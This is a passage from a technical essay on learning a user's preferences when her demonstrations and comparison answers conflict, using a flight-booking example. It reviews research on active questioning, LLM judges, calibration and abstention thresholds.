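When the learner doesn't know the cause, it can ask about the cause directly. Did Alice take the cheap flight for its price, or because nothing else was free? If these explanations are equally likely and she gives the right one 90% of the time, her reply is worth 0.53 bits about the cause. The best question depends on which explanations are plausible:

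| Possible cause of the conflict | How to check it | What to change if confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| The fast flight had sold out | Ask which flights she could have taken | The list of options behind the booking |
| The cheap flight left from a nearby airport | Ask whether she would take it from another airport | The list of features |
| Her employer chose the flight | Ask what she would book for herself | Whose wishes the booking represents |
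| She tends to take the first result | Shuffle the results and watch what she books | The model of how she chooses |
| She overlooked the price on the comparison screen | Repeat the question with the total cost in large type | The weight on her earlier answers |

Confirming a cause can remove the conflict without deciding between the sources. Alice took the cheap flight in 29 of her 47 bookings. Suppose she explains that the fast flight had sold out on 20 of those occasions, although the assistant's record listed it as available. She had only one option then, so those 20 bookings contain no information about her reward. The other 27 include 18 fast flights, which gives a margin of 0.7 with a spread of 0.4. The ratio of the gap to the combined spread falls from 3.4 to 0.9, which is too small to be evidence of conflict.

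But people can't always explain their own choices. Alice may not know that she tends to take the first result, and would probably give a sensible-sounding reason if asked. The table therefore lists an experiment for that case. The assistant can also check her explanations against other evidence, such as past seat availability.

### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced DemPref. In simulation, DemPref with one demonstration and ten answers to preference questions learned rewards as accurately as a learner without demonstrations did with 30 answers on a driving task, 35 on a lunar landing and 20 on a robot arm. In a study with 15 people and a real arm, participants preferred DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions to a method that used five demonstrations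 (p = 0.02).

Bıyık and colleagues prove that the learner should collect demonstrations before asking questions. A demonstration provides the same amount of information whenever the person gives it, but the learner can choose better questions after seeing one.

If the demonstrator doesn't fit the Boltzmann model, the same order can hide a conflict. Suppose Alice's bookings leave the assistant 99% sure that she prefers cheap flights. Even if her answer were perfectly reliable, the assistant would expect to gain only 0.08 bits by asking about that preference, compared with 1 bit if it had no opinion. It will therefore ask about airlines or departure times, where it is less certain, and may never discover that the bookings misled it. Palan and colleagues saw a milder version on the simulated arm, where three demonstrations led to slower learning than one, because, they explain, additional poor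 demonstrations concentrate the belief further from the true reward.

### Telling the person what the robot doubts

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this overconfidence by discarding what the demonstrations seem to show about features the person neglected. The method starts from a diagnosis that sorts the features into three groups: those the person demonstrated well, those they demonstrated poorly, and those irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps its belief about the first group, starts again with no opinion about the second, and assumes the weights on the third are close to zero. It then chooses questions by information gain, which leads it to ask about the neglected features. The robot can also explain what it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on that.

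Across 20 simulated combinations of task and neglected features, the revised starting belief led to a score 13.0% higher than standard question selection did after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions, when the simulated demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and the direction a utensil pointed.

Merker and colleagues then tested the two parts separately with 12 people, who each tried all four combinations of standard or revised belief, with or without explanations. In each combination, participants answered ten questions for each of two tasks, choosing between simulated trajectories of an arm carrying coffee. One task began with a poor estimate of how the participant wanted the arm to behave around a laptop, and the other began with a poor estimate of how it should behave around a nearby human.

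Both the revised belief and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and each helped more when combined with the other (p = 0.002). Explanations also made questions easier to answer (p = 0.002), made their purpose clearer (p = 0.026) and reduced reported workload (p = 0.002). Explanations did not significantly improve participants' sense that they could express what the robot needed to learn. Participants' rankings of the four combinations did not differ significantly.

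These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers told participants the task's four goals, so participants did not have to work out what they wanted. The researchers also gave the robot the correct diagnosis of which feature was neglected. A wrong diagnosis makes the robot forget something it had learned correctly, which lowered its initial score in some simulations. The study resembles a conflict between demonstrations and comparisons, because the answers corrected a wrong starting belief. But it tested whether people could help the robot recover a known goal, not which source to trust when the goal is in dispute.

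The explanations would also need to change for a conflict like Alice's. In them, the robot asks the person to consider only the neglected feature, and it interprets the answer as if the other features didn't exist. If the assistant asked Alice to look only at price, she would choose the cheaper flight, as both of her rewards predict. Her rewards differ in how much money an hour is worth, so she has to consider price and time together. Merker and colleagues found a related problem in simulation. With one neglected feature, learning with explanations improved at first and then declined, because the answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the others. One participant in the study was unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

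### Passing the decision to a stronger model

People can't answer the many thousands of questions that arise while a language model trains. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead use a fast reward model and defer to a slower, more accurate language model where its prediction is uncertain. The reward model reads a prompt with two answers and predicts the difference in reward, which avoids the zero-point problem of scoring each answer separately.

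The measure of uncertainty for a pair is

u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ)

φ is a list of numbers derived from the model's internal representation of the pair. Σ describes how much uncertainty remains after training about the weights on those numbers, and λ is a scaling factor. If the training data included many similar pairs, φᵀΣφ is small and u is close to 1. For unfamiliar pairs, u is larger. The fast model decides every pair with u below a chosen threshold, and the judge, DeepSeek-R1, decides the rest.

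Xu and colleagues trained the fast model on 6,766 pairs, then tested it on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two collections of answer pairs with known correct choices. As a control, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

| Test set | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy when sending uncertain pairs | Accuracy when sending random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
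| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The judge took longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones, but choosing pairs by uncertainty still gave higher accuracy in about the same total time. On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs to the judge took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy. Sending a random 42.5% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%. Using the judge for every pair took 1,113 seconds.

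The benefit was smaller when Xu and colleagues used the system to train a language model. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the trained model's win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs, and 28.5% when it decided a random 17.5%. On another test, MT-Bench, the best score was the same whether the judge decided uncertain pairs or random ones.

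This method would probably not send Alice's conflict to the judge. It measures how unfamiliar a pair is, and her records contain many choices between fast and cheap flights. Those pairs would be familiar to a model trained on both records, though their results would be nearly even. Xu and colleagues deliberately leave such pairs to the fast model, reasoning that a judge can't do much about disagreement inherent in people's preferences. To send Alice's conflict to the judge, a learner would need to route pairs by the gap between its two rewards instead.

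Even then, the judge is another model, not Alice. The accuracy figures depend on each pair having a correct answer that the judge can find by careful reasoning. A stronger model may predict what most travellers would choose, but that doesn't establish what an hour is worth to her. Its judgment would add a third source of feedback, with its own biases.

A judge could still check facts in the dispute, such as whether the fast flight had sold out or whether the comparison screen left out baggage fees. If the facts don't resolve the conflict, the decision should go back to Alice. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators, but for a personal preference, an annotator other than Alice would have the same limitation as the judge.

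### When asking does not settle the conflict

Questions take time and attention. In the study by Palan and colleagues, the robot needed about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several participants complained about the wait. Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use than giving demonstrations alone (p = 0.297), and one found it hard to tell what the questions were about. Answering questions is less physically tiring than guiding a robot arm by hand. Merker and colleagues' participants gave physical demand an average rating of 3.8, compared with 31.7 from a separate group who had guided an arm, though overall workload did not differ significantly. Bıyık and colleagues account for the burden of answering by subtracting a penalty from each question's information gain.

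A robot's questions can also mislead the person about what it knows. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that knows how to stack dishes but is unsure how high to carry them. Its most informative question might compare a low path that ends with the dishes stacked and a high path that doesn't. The person may conclude that the robot still hasn't learned to stack. Habibian and colleagues propose choosing questions that are informative and also reveal what the robot has learned. They report that this kept people better informed without slowing the robot's learning.

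Wording may also affect the answer. The assistant could ask whether Alice would pay $8 to save eight hours, or whether she would accept eight more hours of travel to save $8. Both questions describe the choice between the $1 and $9 flights, but the first starts from the cheap flight and the second from the fast one. If her answer changes with the wording, the assistant should not treat either answer as settling the conflict. The explanations that Merker and colleagues use affect answers by design, since they direct attention to one feature.

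Alice may also have no settled preference. Bıyık and colleagues allow for this with an "About Equal" option, which a person is more likely to choose when the difference in reward is smaller. In the version they tested, a person would choose it about 46% of the time when the two alternatives have the same reward and 10% of the time when they differ by three units. Adding the option consistently reduced wrong answers in simulation.

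However, this model treats "About Equal" as a sign that the rewards are close, whereas Alice might choose it because she can't decide how to trade money against time. To help distinguish the two, the assistant can ask again with one flight a dollar cheaper. If Alice was indifferent, she should now choose that flight. If she still can't decide, she is probably unsure about the trade-off. Recording her answer as a tie would then lead the assistant to infer a precise value for her time, which she has never settled on.

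Another approach is to show Alice the inconsistency and ask which record she endorses. Iterated Correction, a variant of DemPref, does part of this. It asks the person to rank their own demonstration alongside two new trajectories, so they can reject what they did earlier. In simulation, it improved learning in three of four settings and helped more when the demonstration was poor. But Palan and colleagues left it out of their study with people, so they did not find out how often participants would reject their own demonstrations. Basu and colleagues came closer by having drivers rate their own disguised driving style, but they did not ask the drivers whether their driving or their ratings should count.

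Alice's answer may also be biased when the assistant asks her to choose between her records. If she answers comparison questions to look like someone who values her time, she may endorse the comparison reward for the same reason. The assistant could instead reserve a flight and let her cancel it for free. Keeping or cancelling a real booking has consequences, unlike a survey answer, and it doesn't depend on the order of search results. She might keep a flight only because cancelling is a nuisance, so the assistant should reserve the cheap flight on some trips and the fast one on others.

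## Setting the threshold for abstaining or asking

Every question takes some of Alice's time, so the assistant should not ask every time her two records differ slightly. It needs a threshold, a level of doubt above which it asks and below which it books. An engineer can set this threshold using the harm a mistake would do, the false-alarm rate of a conflict test, cases with known answers, or the number of questions Alice is willing to answer. The research on these methods concerns classifiers, treatment decisions and language models. None of it studies conflicts between demonstrations and comparisons, so applying it to Alice's flights is an extrapolation.

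### Weighing a question against a mistake

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) traces the cost approach to a rule that Chow published in 1970. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and 0.1 for asking a question. If the system is right with probability c, answering without asking has an expected penalty of 1 − c, while asking always has a penalty of 0.1. The system should therefore ask when 1 − c is above 0.1, that is, when c is below 90%.

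Some mistakes cost more than others, so the general rule compares expected losses:

ask if [min over a of E(loss of a)] > cost of asking

Here a ranges over the available options. For the flights, the loss is regret. Let p be the probability that the comparison reward is right, and assume the demonstration reward is right otherwise.

| Flight | Expected regret | Best choice when p is |
|---|---|---|
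| $1, 9 h | 64p | below 0.125 |
| $2, 5 h | 5 + 24p | 0.125 to 0.59 |
| $6, 2 h | 38 − 32p | 0.59 to 0.81 |
| $9, 1 h | 64 − 64p | above 0.81 |

If Alice's answer would reveal which reward is right, asking removes all the regret, so the value of asking equals the lowest expected regret among the four flights. At p = 0.5, the $2 flight has the lowest expected regret, 17. If asking carries a penalty of 10, it is worthwhile when p is between about 0.21 and 0.84. The lowest expected regret peaks at about 19.1, when p is 0.59, so asking is never worthwhile if the penalty is above that peak.

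A fixed confidence threshold would not distinguish p = 0.2 from p = 0.8, because the assistant is equally confident at both, but it should ask only at 0.8. The best compromise there is the $6 flight, with an expected regret of 12.4, compared with 9.8 for the $2 flight at 0.2.

The calculation also assumes that Alice's answer is always right. If it is right 90% of the time, some regret remains after she replies, and the range in which a question costing 10 is worth asking shrinks to between about 0.48 and 0.71. At 80%, that question is never worth asking. But if a fully reliable answer would settle this booking and nine more like it, it removes ten times as much regret, and the range widens to between about 0.02 and 0.98.

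Alice's records don't give the cost of a question in units of regret. Franc and colleagues note that this cost is hard to define when mistakes and abstentions have different physical units, and here a mistake means a worse flight and an abstention means an interruption. The two rewards also need a common scale, as they did for the cautious rules. Multiplying the demonstration reward by 0.25 lowers the peak from 19.1 to about 8.6, so the assistant would never ask a question that costs 10.

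We also need a value for p. A conflict test does not provide one, so setting p to 0.5 is an assumption.

Both rewards may also be wrong. Suppose the correct weights are their averages, −5 per dollar and −5 per hour. At p = 0.5 the assistant would book the $2 flight, the best one, without asking. If it asked Alice to choose between her two records and followed her choice, it would book the $1 or the $9 flight, and she would lose 15 units.

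Even a well-chosen cost gives the wrong threshold if the system's probabilities are wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and abstentions when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. In *Trust or Escalate* (2024), Jung, Brahman and Choi used GPT-4 to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. They wanted 85% agreement with people, so in one test they accepted every judgement with a model confidence of at least 85%. This rule accepted 95.2% of the cases but reached the target in only one of 1,000 runs.

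### Fixing the false-alarm rate

With a conflict test, the engineer doesn't have to specify how bad each kind of mistake would be. The engineer instead chooses how often the test may raise an alarm when there is no conflict, usually 5% of the time. For the earlier ratio of the gap to the combined standard error, a 5% rate means flagging any value above 1.96. This controls false alarms but doesn't account for how much a difference matters. Suppose that with unlimited data Alice's comparison answers would put the value of an hour at $9.00 and her bookings would put it at $9.10. If each estimate has a standard error of 2 cents, the test will flag the difference about 94% of the time, even though both values lead to the same choice among the four flights.

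Now suppose the two values are $9 and $1, and each estimate has a standard error of $4. The test will flag this difference only about 29% of the time. The $9 flight is the better choice under the first value, and the $2 flight is better under the second. If an hour is really worth $9 to Alice, taking the $2 flight costs her the equivalent of $29.

An engineer can partly repair the test by choosing the smallest difference that matters, say $1, and looking at the 95% confidence interval for the gap. If the estimates equaled the values above, the first interval would run from about 4 to 16 cents, entirely below $1, so the assistant could ignore the difference. The second would run from about −$3 to $19, which includes both negligible and important differences. The assistant should then collect more data or ask, instead of treating the test's failure to detect a difference as evidence of agreement.

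Choosing $1 means judging which differences matter, and the right figure depends on the flights on offer. The $6 and $9 flights are equally good when an hour is worth $3. Estimates of $2.90 and $3.10 therefore recommend different flights, but following the wrong estimate costs Alice only 10 cents. The engineer has to calculate the regret to find out which differences matter, so the test doesn't save the work it was meant to save.

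The 5% rate is the share of cases without a real conflict that trigger an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases contain a real conflict and the test detects 80% of them. It will raise 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones from the other 900 cases, so 36% of the alarms are false. If real conflicts are rarer, that share is higher.

A test also gives one side the benefit of the doubt. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, use one to decide whether a new policy should replace an existing baseline. Their method first learns policies that may abstain in some cases, and fills in those cases with the baseline's decision. It then tests each policy on separate data and adopts the first one for which

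estimated improvement − z × standard error > 0

With five candidates and an overall error limit of 5%, each test uses a 1% limit, which makes z about 2.33. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the method wrongly adopted a policy at most 5% of the time. With 1,000 or more observations, it found improvements more often than the alternatives, but with 500 or fewer, a simpler method did better. Alice's two records contain 82 choices in total.

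If the assistant used such a test with her bookings as the baseline, it would keep buying cheap flights until the evidence against them was strong, whereas with her comparison answers as the baseline, it would keep buying fast ones. With little data, the choice of baseline would determine which flights it bought, and the 5% limit gives no basis for choosing the baseline.

### Calibrating on cases with known answers

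To calibrate the system, the engineer sets a target, such as an error rate of at most 5% among the cases the system decides alone. The engineer then runs the system on cases with known correct answers and chooses a confidence threshold that meets the target.

The calculation has to allow for luck. If the system accepts n of these cases and gets k of them wrong, an upper bound on its true error rate is

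the largest R for which P(k or fewer errors in n cases, given an error rate of R) ≥ δ

δ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. With no errors, the probability is (1 − R)ⁿ, so the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n). For δ = 0.05, 59 accepted cases without an error give a bound of just under 5%. A single error raises the number of cases needed to 93, and two errors raise it to 124.

Trying many thresholds and keeping the one that performs best would make the bound too optimistic. Jung and colleagues avoid this by fixing the order in advance. They start with the strictest threshold, lower it in steps, and stop when the bound first exceeds the target. A chain of language models then judges each case, starting with the cheapest. If a model's confidence is above its threshold, the system accepts its judgment. Otherwise, the system passes the case to a stronger model, and it abstains if the strongest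 model's confidence is also too low.

Jung and colleagues calibrated the chain on 500 human judgements, with δ at 0.1. For summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement, the system decided 55.7% of the cases and met the target in 90.8% of runs. For chatbot answers, with a target of 85%, it decided 63.2% and met the target in 91.0%. They also tried using GPT-4 as the only judge and taking the loosest threshold at which measured agreement exceeded the target. This met the target in only 47.5% and 54.4% of runs, mostly because it made no allowance for chance error in the calibration sample.

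Conformal prediction, a related method, gives a simple rule for when a robot or an assistant should ask for help. Suppose the assistant has 99 past choices between two flights for which the right answer is known. Each case's score is one minus the probability the assistant gave to the right flight, and the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If the cutoff is 0.7, the assistant keeps every flight it gives a probability of at least 0.3. When the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, it keeps both flights and asks Alice, but when they are 0.8 and 0.2, it keeps only the more probable flight and books it.

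If new cases resemble the old ones, the flights kept will include the right one at least 90% of the time. This 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, whereas Jung and colleagues' guarantee holds for the particular set collected, except with probability δ. The average also includes the cases in which the assistant asks. When the assistant keeps both flights, it can't have dropped the right one, so all the errors occur in the bookings it makes without asking. If it asks half the time, the error rate on the other half can be 20%.

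A bound on the average error rate can also hide errors concentrated in one type of case. Suppose 90% of Alice's flights are by day, where the assistant errs 2% of the time, and 10% are overnight, where it errs 30% of the time. The overall error rate is 4.8%, so the assistant meets a 5% target without asking any questions. Under the cost rule, with a mistake weighted at 1 and a question at 0.1, it would ask about every overnight flight. Franc and colleagues show formally that the best threshold for a target average is never stricter than the target itself, and that low error rates on safe cases can offset high error rates on risky ones.

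The guarantee also depends on the mix of cases staying the same. If Alice changes jobs and half her trips become overnight ones, the error rate rises to 16%, even though the assistant is no worse at either kind of trip. Jung and colleagues tested a milder change by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and judging answers from another. Their system still met its target in more than 90% of runs, though it decided slightly fewer cases. This is encouraging for new chatbots, but it is weak evidence about a person whose circumstances have changed, because both groups came from the same dataset of conversations.

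### Working within a review budget

Sometimes the limit is the number of cases a person can review. Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, study a classifier that may abstain on a fixed share of cases for free. They have in mind situations where nobody can give abstention a precise cost but reviewers can handle only so many cases. If η is the probability that the first of two labels is right, the best classifier abstains when

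|η − 1/2| < γ

where γ is as large as the budget allows. The classifier therefore abstains on the cases nearest to an even chance.

Asking about the decisions most likely to be wrong minimises the number of errors, which suits a classifier whose errors are all equally bad. Alice's assistant should instead rank its bookings by expected regret. An even chance of losing 2 units has an expected regret of 1, while a 20% chance of losing 64 has an expected regret of 12.8. If Alice makes 200 bookings a year and will answer ten questions, the assistant should ask about the ten bookings with the highest expected regret.

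It can't rank a year's bookings in advance, so it has to estimate a cutoff from earlier ones. This doesn't require the right answers, which is an advantage over calibration. The proven margin of error is wide, however. With 10,000 unlabelled cases, the formula of Shekhar and colleagues allows the estimated share of abstentions to be wrong by about 28 percentage points, far more than a 5% budget. Cutoffs can be much more accurate in practice. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, set cutoffs for language models on held-out data, and the actual abstention rate differed from the intended one by less than 1.2 percentage points on average.

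A cutoff fitted to one set of cases may flag a very different share of another. Xu and colleagues chose several uncertainty thresholds by hand for sending pairs of answers to a stronger judge. At a threshold of 1.30, their system sent 42.5% of the pairs in RewardBench but only 9.0% of the pairs that came up while training a language model. An engineer who planned around the RewardBench rate would have expected nearly five times as many judgements as the system needed during training.

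Fixing the share instead of the cutoff creates the opposite problem. In a quiet year, the assistant would use its ten questions on bookings that hardly matter. If Alice moved to another city and 40 of her 200 bookings became seriously contested, it would still ask about only ten of them and decide the other 30 alone. A budget limits the reviewer's work, but somebody still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

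Franc and colleagues prove that the cost rule, the target error rate and the budget all lead to a rule of the same form. The system decides when its expected loss is below a threshold, abstains when it is above, and may need to choose at random exactly at the threshold. The three differ only in whether someone must supply a cost, an error rate or a share of cases. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) tries to do without such a number. Its method learns a threshold for each class from a randomness property that, according to the paper, any set of rejected cases should have. This still requires a judgement, because the engineer has to accept randomness as the reason to abstain, whatever is at stake in each case.

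### What the fallback is worth

Abstaining is only sensible if something useful happens next. Sawarni and colleagues make this explicit for choices between two options, such as treating a patient or not. A policy that abstains receives the average value of the two options plus a fixed bonus. If the values were known, choosing the better option would give the average plus half the difference between them. The policy should therefore abstain when

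difference between the options < 2 × bonus

Suppose one flight is worth 10 to Alice and another is worth 4. If we assume a bonus of 2 for handing over the decision, abstaining is worth 9, so the assistant should book the better flight. With a bonus of 4, abstaining is worth 11, so the assistant should hand the decision over. The right choice for the same two flights therefore depends on the assumed bonus.

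In practice the values are uncertain, so the method looks for disagreement. It finds the policy that performs best on half the data, collects others that perform nearly as well, and considers abstaining where one of these disagrees with the best. It then uses the other half of the data, with the bonus included, to choose which version to keep. This resembles disagreement between two learned rewards, but all the policies learn from the same records of treatments and outcomes.

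Sawarni and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best policy that never abstains is at most proportional to 1/(bonus × n), where n is the number of observations and the bonus is the reward for abstaining. Halving the bonus therefore doubles this bound. The guarantee also counts the bonus as real value, but patients don't receive that value if the doctor who takes the difficult cases does no better than a coin flip.

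The paper offers one way to derive the bonus. Suppose outcomes may have shifted by up to some amount since the data were collected, and a policy that abstains picks one of the two options at random. Planning for the worst such shift is then equivalent to using a bonus of half that amount. This makes the bonus interpretable, but someone has to specify how much outcomes may have shifted.

Davidov and colleagues study the same trade-off in language models that solve mathematics problems. A small network reads the model's internal state after each token and estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct. The model stops when this chance falls below the value of the fallback, such as passing the problem to an expert. If the model abstains on a share a of problems, the overall value is

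a × (value of the fallback) + (1 − a) × (accuracy on the rest)

On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Phi-3 answered 16% correctly without abstaining. When it abstained on 90% of problems, its accuracy on the rest was 64%, about double that of the best alternative method. These figures imply that abstaining at this rate beats never abstaining only if the fallback used when it abstains is worth more than about 0.11 of a correct answer. For Qwen2.5, whose accuracy rose from 43% to 91% at the same rate, the fallback has to be worth more than about 0.38.

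How accurate the estimates must be depends on how the engineer sets the threshold. If the aim is to abstain on a fixed share of problems, the estimates only need to rank the problems correctly. If the threshold is the value of the fallback, the estimates must be calibrated, so that an estimate of 0.3 means a 30% chance of success. Davidov and colleagues found that calibration could be improved.

They also assume the fallback is worth the same in every case, and leave a variable value to later work. For Alice's assistant, the value would vary a lot. Asking her while she is at her desk does little harm, but if she is asleep and the fares are about to expire, asking may mean losing every flight. A threshold that suits the first situation would make the assistant ask far too readily in the second.

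### Who supplies the right answer

Calibration works in these studies because the right answer is clearly defined. Davidov and colleagues use the solution to a mathematics problem. Jung and colleagues use human preference labels, taking the majority when several people judged the same pair. Bobu and colleagues had a similar advantage in calibrating their robot's response to pushes, because they had told people which feature to correct. But when Alice's bookings conflict with her comparison answers, the right answer is itself in dispute.

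Using either record as the reference would decide the dispute in advance. If the engineer calibrates on new comparison answers, the comparison reward will look accurate, and the assistant will follow it and ask few questions. With new bookings, the demonstration reward will look accurate instead. Both guarantees could be mathematically valid, because each limits disagreement only with its own reference.

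A fair calibration therefore needs a third source of feedback, such as asking Alice after a trip whether she would book the same flight again, or reserving a flight that she can cancel for free. This source will also make errors, and if they are unrelated to the assistant's errors, they make the assistant look less accurate than it is. An assistant that is wrong 2% of the time, checked against a reference that is wrong 5% of the time, will appear to be wrong 6.8% of the time, and so will appear to miss a 5% error target that it meets.

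Errors shared by the assistant and the reference are more dangerous because the measured error leaves them out. For example, Alice might overlook prices on the comparison screen and again when she looks back on a trip. If the assistant is wrong in 30% of cases and the reference makes the same mistake in two thirds of those, the measured error is only 10%. Collecting more reference answers would make that figure more precise but no closer to 30%.

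One person is also unlikely to provide enough answers. A 5% bound requires at least 59 accepted cases, and Alice has made only 47 bookings. If she gave ten reference answers and the assistant got all ten right, the bound would be about 26%. The problem is worse for contested cases, where the guarantee matters most. If six of 59 error-free cases were contested, the bound for contested cases alone would be about 39%.

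Pooling data from many customers would supply more cases, but the guarantee would then apply to the average customer. A 5% error rate across all customers could mean that the system is wrong every time about one customer in twenty. Jung and colleagues found that people agreed less on the pairs where their system abstained (0.815) than on the pairs it decided (0.902), so it could recognise divisive cases. But travellers might agree almost unanimously about a flight on which Alice's own two records conflict.

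The assistant also needs reference answers for bookings it did not flag, because otherwise it never learns how often it was wrong about them. It should check a random sample of the bookings it made alone, for example by asking Alice about one in ten afterwards. These checks can also reveal that her circumstances have changed. In the example of day and overnight trips, 59 checks would turn up about three errors before the new job and about nine after it.

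The assistant could use a trusted third source to learn Alice's reward directly, as well as to set the threshold. But feedback used to train the reward can't also serve as an independent test of it, so the assistant has to divide the small supply of this feedback between the two uses. Before it can do either, someone has to decide that a cancelled reservation or a remark after a trip represents what Alice wants better than her bookings and comparison answers do. Alice is the obvious person to decide, although her reply would also be feedback.
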